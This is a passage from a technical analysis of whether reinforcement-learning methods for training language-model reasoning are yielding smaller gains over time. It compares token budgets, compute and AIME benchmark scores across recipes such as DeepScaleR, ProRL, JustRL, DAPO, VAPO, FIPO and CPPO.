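Their figure for DeepScaleR, 2.2 billion tokens, is too low. DeepScaleR trained for 1,750 steps, each with 128 problems and eight answers per problem, which comes to 14 billion tokens even at its shortest length limit. Adding up its three stages gives 22 billion, ten times the printed figure, so the error is probably a wrong exponent. DeepScaleR's developers also doubled the number of answers per problem in the later stages, which raises the total to about 36 billion.

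The GPU-hours for ProRL come from Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, who continued training the same model.

| Recipe | Token budget (billions) | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 36 | 3,800 (A100) | 44.9% |
| ProRL, second version | 280 | over 20,000 (H100) | 53.1% |
| JustRL | 144 | 11,500 (A800) | 54.9% |

From DeepScaleR to ProRL, the score rose by about 2.8 points per doubling of the token budget. At that rate, a recipe with JustRL's budget would score about 50.4%, but JustRL scored 4.5 points higher. By this measure, the last step was larger than it looks. But the result depends heavily on how many answers ProRL is assumed to have discarded. If it discarded none, its budget was 140 billion tokens and JustRL's advantage falls to 1.6 points. ProRL also spent part of its compute on programming, science and logic problems, which these benchmarks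 do not test.

The budgets are upper limits because the estimate assumes that answers fill the whole context. JustRL's answers averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the run, less than a third of that length.

### Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024

In a second series, developers tested their own methods on Qwen2.5-32B and averaged each AIME 2024 score over 32 attempts per problem. Two of the methods, T-PPO and FIPO, have not appeared earlier in this report.

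*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes T-PPO, which lets the policy learn from unfinished answers. At each step, the software generates at most 8,000 more tokens of each answer. Unfinished answers continue in the next step, and new problems replace the finished ones, so GPUs don't sit idle until the longest answer is finished. To compute advantages where an answer breaks off, T-PPO assumes the next token would leave the critic's prediction unchanged. The critic learns only from finished answers.

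FIPO tries to identify important tokens without a critic. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, multiply each token's advantage by a weight that depends on how the policy has changed on the tokens from that point on:

$$f_t = \text{clip}\Big(\exp \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \Delta \log p_k,\ 1,\ 1.2\Big)$$

Here $\Delta \log p_k$ is the change in the log-probability of token $k$ since sampling, and $\gamma$ is set so that a token's influence halves every 32 tokens. If the token and all those after it have each become 0.2% more likely, the weight is about 1.10. At 0.4%, the weight reaches its limit of 1.2.

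| Method | Date | Critic | Score | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, run by DAPO's developers | March 2025 | no | 30% | | |
| DAPO | March 2025 | no | 50% | 20 over GRPO | 0.85 |
| VAPO | April 2025 | yes | 60.4% | 10.4 over DAPO | 0.42 |
| T-PPO | June 2025 | yes | 61.9% | 1.5 over VAPO | 0.06 |
| FIPO | March 2026 | no | 56% | 6 over DAPO | 0.24 |

The first three gains shrink steadily, from 20 to 10.4 to 1.5 points, only if the series starts from an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's GRPO result. DeepSeek had already reached 47% with GRPO from the same backbone, and measured from that score the gains are 3, 10.4 and 1.5 points.

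FIPO improved on the best critic-free score in the table by 6 points, a year after DAPO. It used DAPO's training problems and code base, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, but 6 points is about the smallest gain that a single run of each method can detect on this exam. Some of the gain also required longer answers, since FIPO's averaged over 10,000 tokens and DAPO's about 4,000. With 32 attempts per problem, FIPO solved only one more problem than DAPO on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

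It is disputed whether FIPO's score should be compared with those of VAPO and T-PPO. Ma and colleagues argue that VAPO and T-PPO bring in outside knowledge because they train their critics with the help of models already fine-tuned on long worked solutions. *VAPO* states that none of its experiments used such data. If Ma and colleagues are right, the critic-based scores belong in a separate series, and some of VAPO's 10-point gain over DAPO came from knowledge that DAPO lacked.

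### Limits of the model and of its training problems

The log-odds adjustment assumes that a model could eventually reach 100%. If reinforcement learning could take the R1-distilled model no higher than 57%, replacing $p/(1-p)$ with $p/(0.57-p)$ would make JustRL's gain 0.64, the same as DeepScaleR's. A limit that low could explain the whole slowdown, but nobody has measured the model's actual limit.

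The number of parameters does not seem to explain such a low limit, since JustRL reached 64.3% on the same benchmarks when it started from Nemotron-1.5B, which is the same size. The limit could still come from what the R1-distilled model had learned before reinforcement learning.

A shortage of useful training problems can look like a limit of the model. Lu and colleagues found that the trained model still produced a mix of right and wrong answers on only about a quarter of ProRL's 136,000 problems. The rest provided no training signal. They built 700,000 new tasks from material that could not be scored automatically, drawn from textbooks, mathematics forums and programming solutions. GPT-5 hid a key passage in each text and wrote plausible wrong alternatives, and the model being trained had to pick the original.

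About 70% of the new tasks gave a useful signal. During another 1,100 H100 GPU-hours of training, the model gained 3.48 points on science benchmarks with the new tasks added and 0.13 with the old problems alone. Across all 15 benchmarks, it also kept improving with the new tasks but gained almost nothing from the old problems alone. GPT-5 chose the passages and alternatives, which may have passed on some of its own knowledge, so the gains may not come only from having more problems.

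On the old problems, the larger Qwen3-4B model stopped improving after about 300 steps, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved for more than 2,000. Further training on those problems lowered the larger model's score by 0.79 points, while adding the new tasks raised it by 2.27. If small model size were the main obstacle, the larger model should have kept improving for longer.

Other models have also resumed improving after an apparent plateau. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a stalled run with a constant learning rate, and another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, after Qwen3-8B had stopped improving. The average score on three competition benchmarks peaked at 66.8%, 4.9 points above the peak with continued ordinary training. Peak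 scores overstate the performance of any method whose score fluctuates, but this comparison used peaks for both methods. These recoveries are evidence against treating a plateau as the limit of what reinforcement learning can add.

### Weak first measurements and stronger baselines

Comparing early gains from original announcements with later gains from careful retests can exaggerate how much the gains have shrunk. DeepScaleR's developers reported a gain of 14.3 points on AIME 2024, but the same model gained 10.3 points in He and colleagues' test and 8.3 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test. The 1.5-billion-parameter series largely avoids this problem because one team tested every model in it.

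Some early gains were real but could happen only once. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training runs mostly taught the expected answer format. It also found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the grade-school problems examined that it had failed before training and solved afterwards. Once a model reliably formats its answers and finds such solutions, later methods have to improve something harder.

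The choice of baseline also changes the apparent size of a gain. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPPO, which lets the trust-region limit vary between tokens, and compares it with GRPO and several newer methods. The table gives average scores on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, with the best of the other methods listed as the rival.

| Starting model | GRPO | Best rival | CPPO | Lead over GRPO | Lead over rival |
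|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 28.8% (CISPO) | 31.9% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9% | 11.9% (CISPO) | 12.8% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0% | 29.7% (MinPRO) | 31.1% | 7.2 | 1.4 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain is either 7.2 or 1.4 points, depending on the baseline. Published gains will therefore shrink as researchers switch from GRPO to stronger baselines, but not all have switched. In May 2026, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* reported a gain of 2.8 points over GRPO across seven benchmarks, using an R1-distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

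If researchers found the easy ideas first, later methods would also show only small leads over the best rival. Separating this effect from that of stronger baselines would require testing old and new techniques on the same recipe. Khatri and colleagues came closest with their removal tests, but the techniques they tested were published within a short period. The results therefore show how much the techniques overlap but give little evidence of whether later ones were worse.

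### Progress that accuracy scores miss

Accuracy had nearly stopped improving by June 2025, when T-PPO gained 1.5 points over VAPO, the smallest gain in the 32-billion-parameter series. But T-PPO made training much faster, taking 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach a similar score.

Some algorithms also have faults that appear only on larger models. In the same comparison that tested CPPO, CISPO scored highest of the older methods on both 1.7-billion-parameter models, but its run on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base collapsed. MinPRO scored 48.1% on that model and GRPO 38.2%, so better algorithms could still bring large gains in 2026, at least over plain GRPO.

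The gap between GRPO and the best older method grew with model size, from 0.9 points on Qwen3-1.7B to 9.9 points on the 30-billion-parameter model. In log-odds, however, the gap was 0.04 on Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained to reason, and between 0.29 and 0.41 on the three base models. Prior training may therefore matter more than size. *Tricks or Traps?*, by Liu and colleagues, likewise reports small gains for aligned models.

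Some of the effort has moved from mathematics to agents that use tools to work through long tasks. Neither series would show progress there, such as SAO's gain on real software bugs.

The largest laboratories publish little about their methods, so the public series may also omit their best ideas. Their models' scores don't show how much the algorithms have improved, because the scores also reflect more compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

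A compute-equivalent gain would put efficiency and accuracy on one scale. It is the factor by which an old recipe's compute would have to grow to match a new recipe's score. The factor depends on the score chosen. VAPO reached DAPO's score of 50% in 60% as many steps, which is a factor of about 1.7 if each step takes the same compute. At VAPO's own score of 60%, there may be no finite factor, because DAPO might never reach that score. An estimate for reasoning training as a whole would measure how much reinforcement learning contributes, but not whether the tricks of 2026 add less than those of 2025.

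### Gains per unit of research

Research effort has grown, but the available counts don't measure it well. Liu and colleagues mention hundreds of publications on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, report a substantial increase since 2025 in papers on how to run such training efficiently and reliably. They kept 301 studies from 6,754 search records (5,797 without exact duplicates). They left out papers that only improve task performance, so their count misses many of the tricks at issue here. Any count of papers also gives a small experiment the same weight as Khatri and colleagues' study, which used 400,000 GPU-hours.

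The 1.5-billion-parameter series at least allows a rough calculation. The score rose by 0.055 log-odds per month between DeepScaleR and the second version of ProRL, and by 0.024 per month from then until JustRL. If research effort stayed constant, productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as progress per unit of research effort, fell by 56%. If effort doubled, it fell by 78%.

Chance could account for much of this. With a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, JustRL's lead over ProRL has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the true lead were one standard error larger than the measured lead, the monthly gain would be 0.062 log-odds, slightly more than before. Productivity would then have fallen only if research effort had grown.
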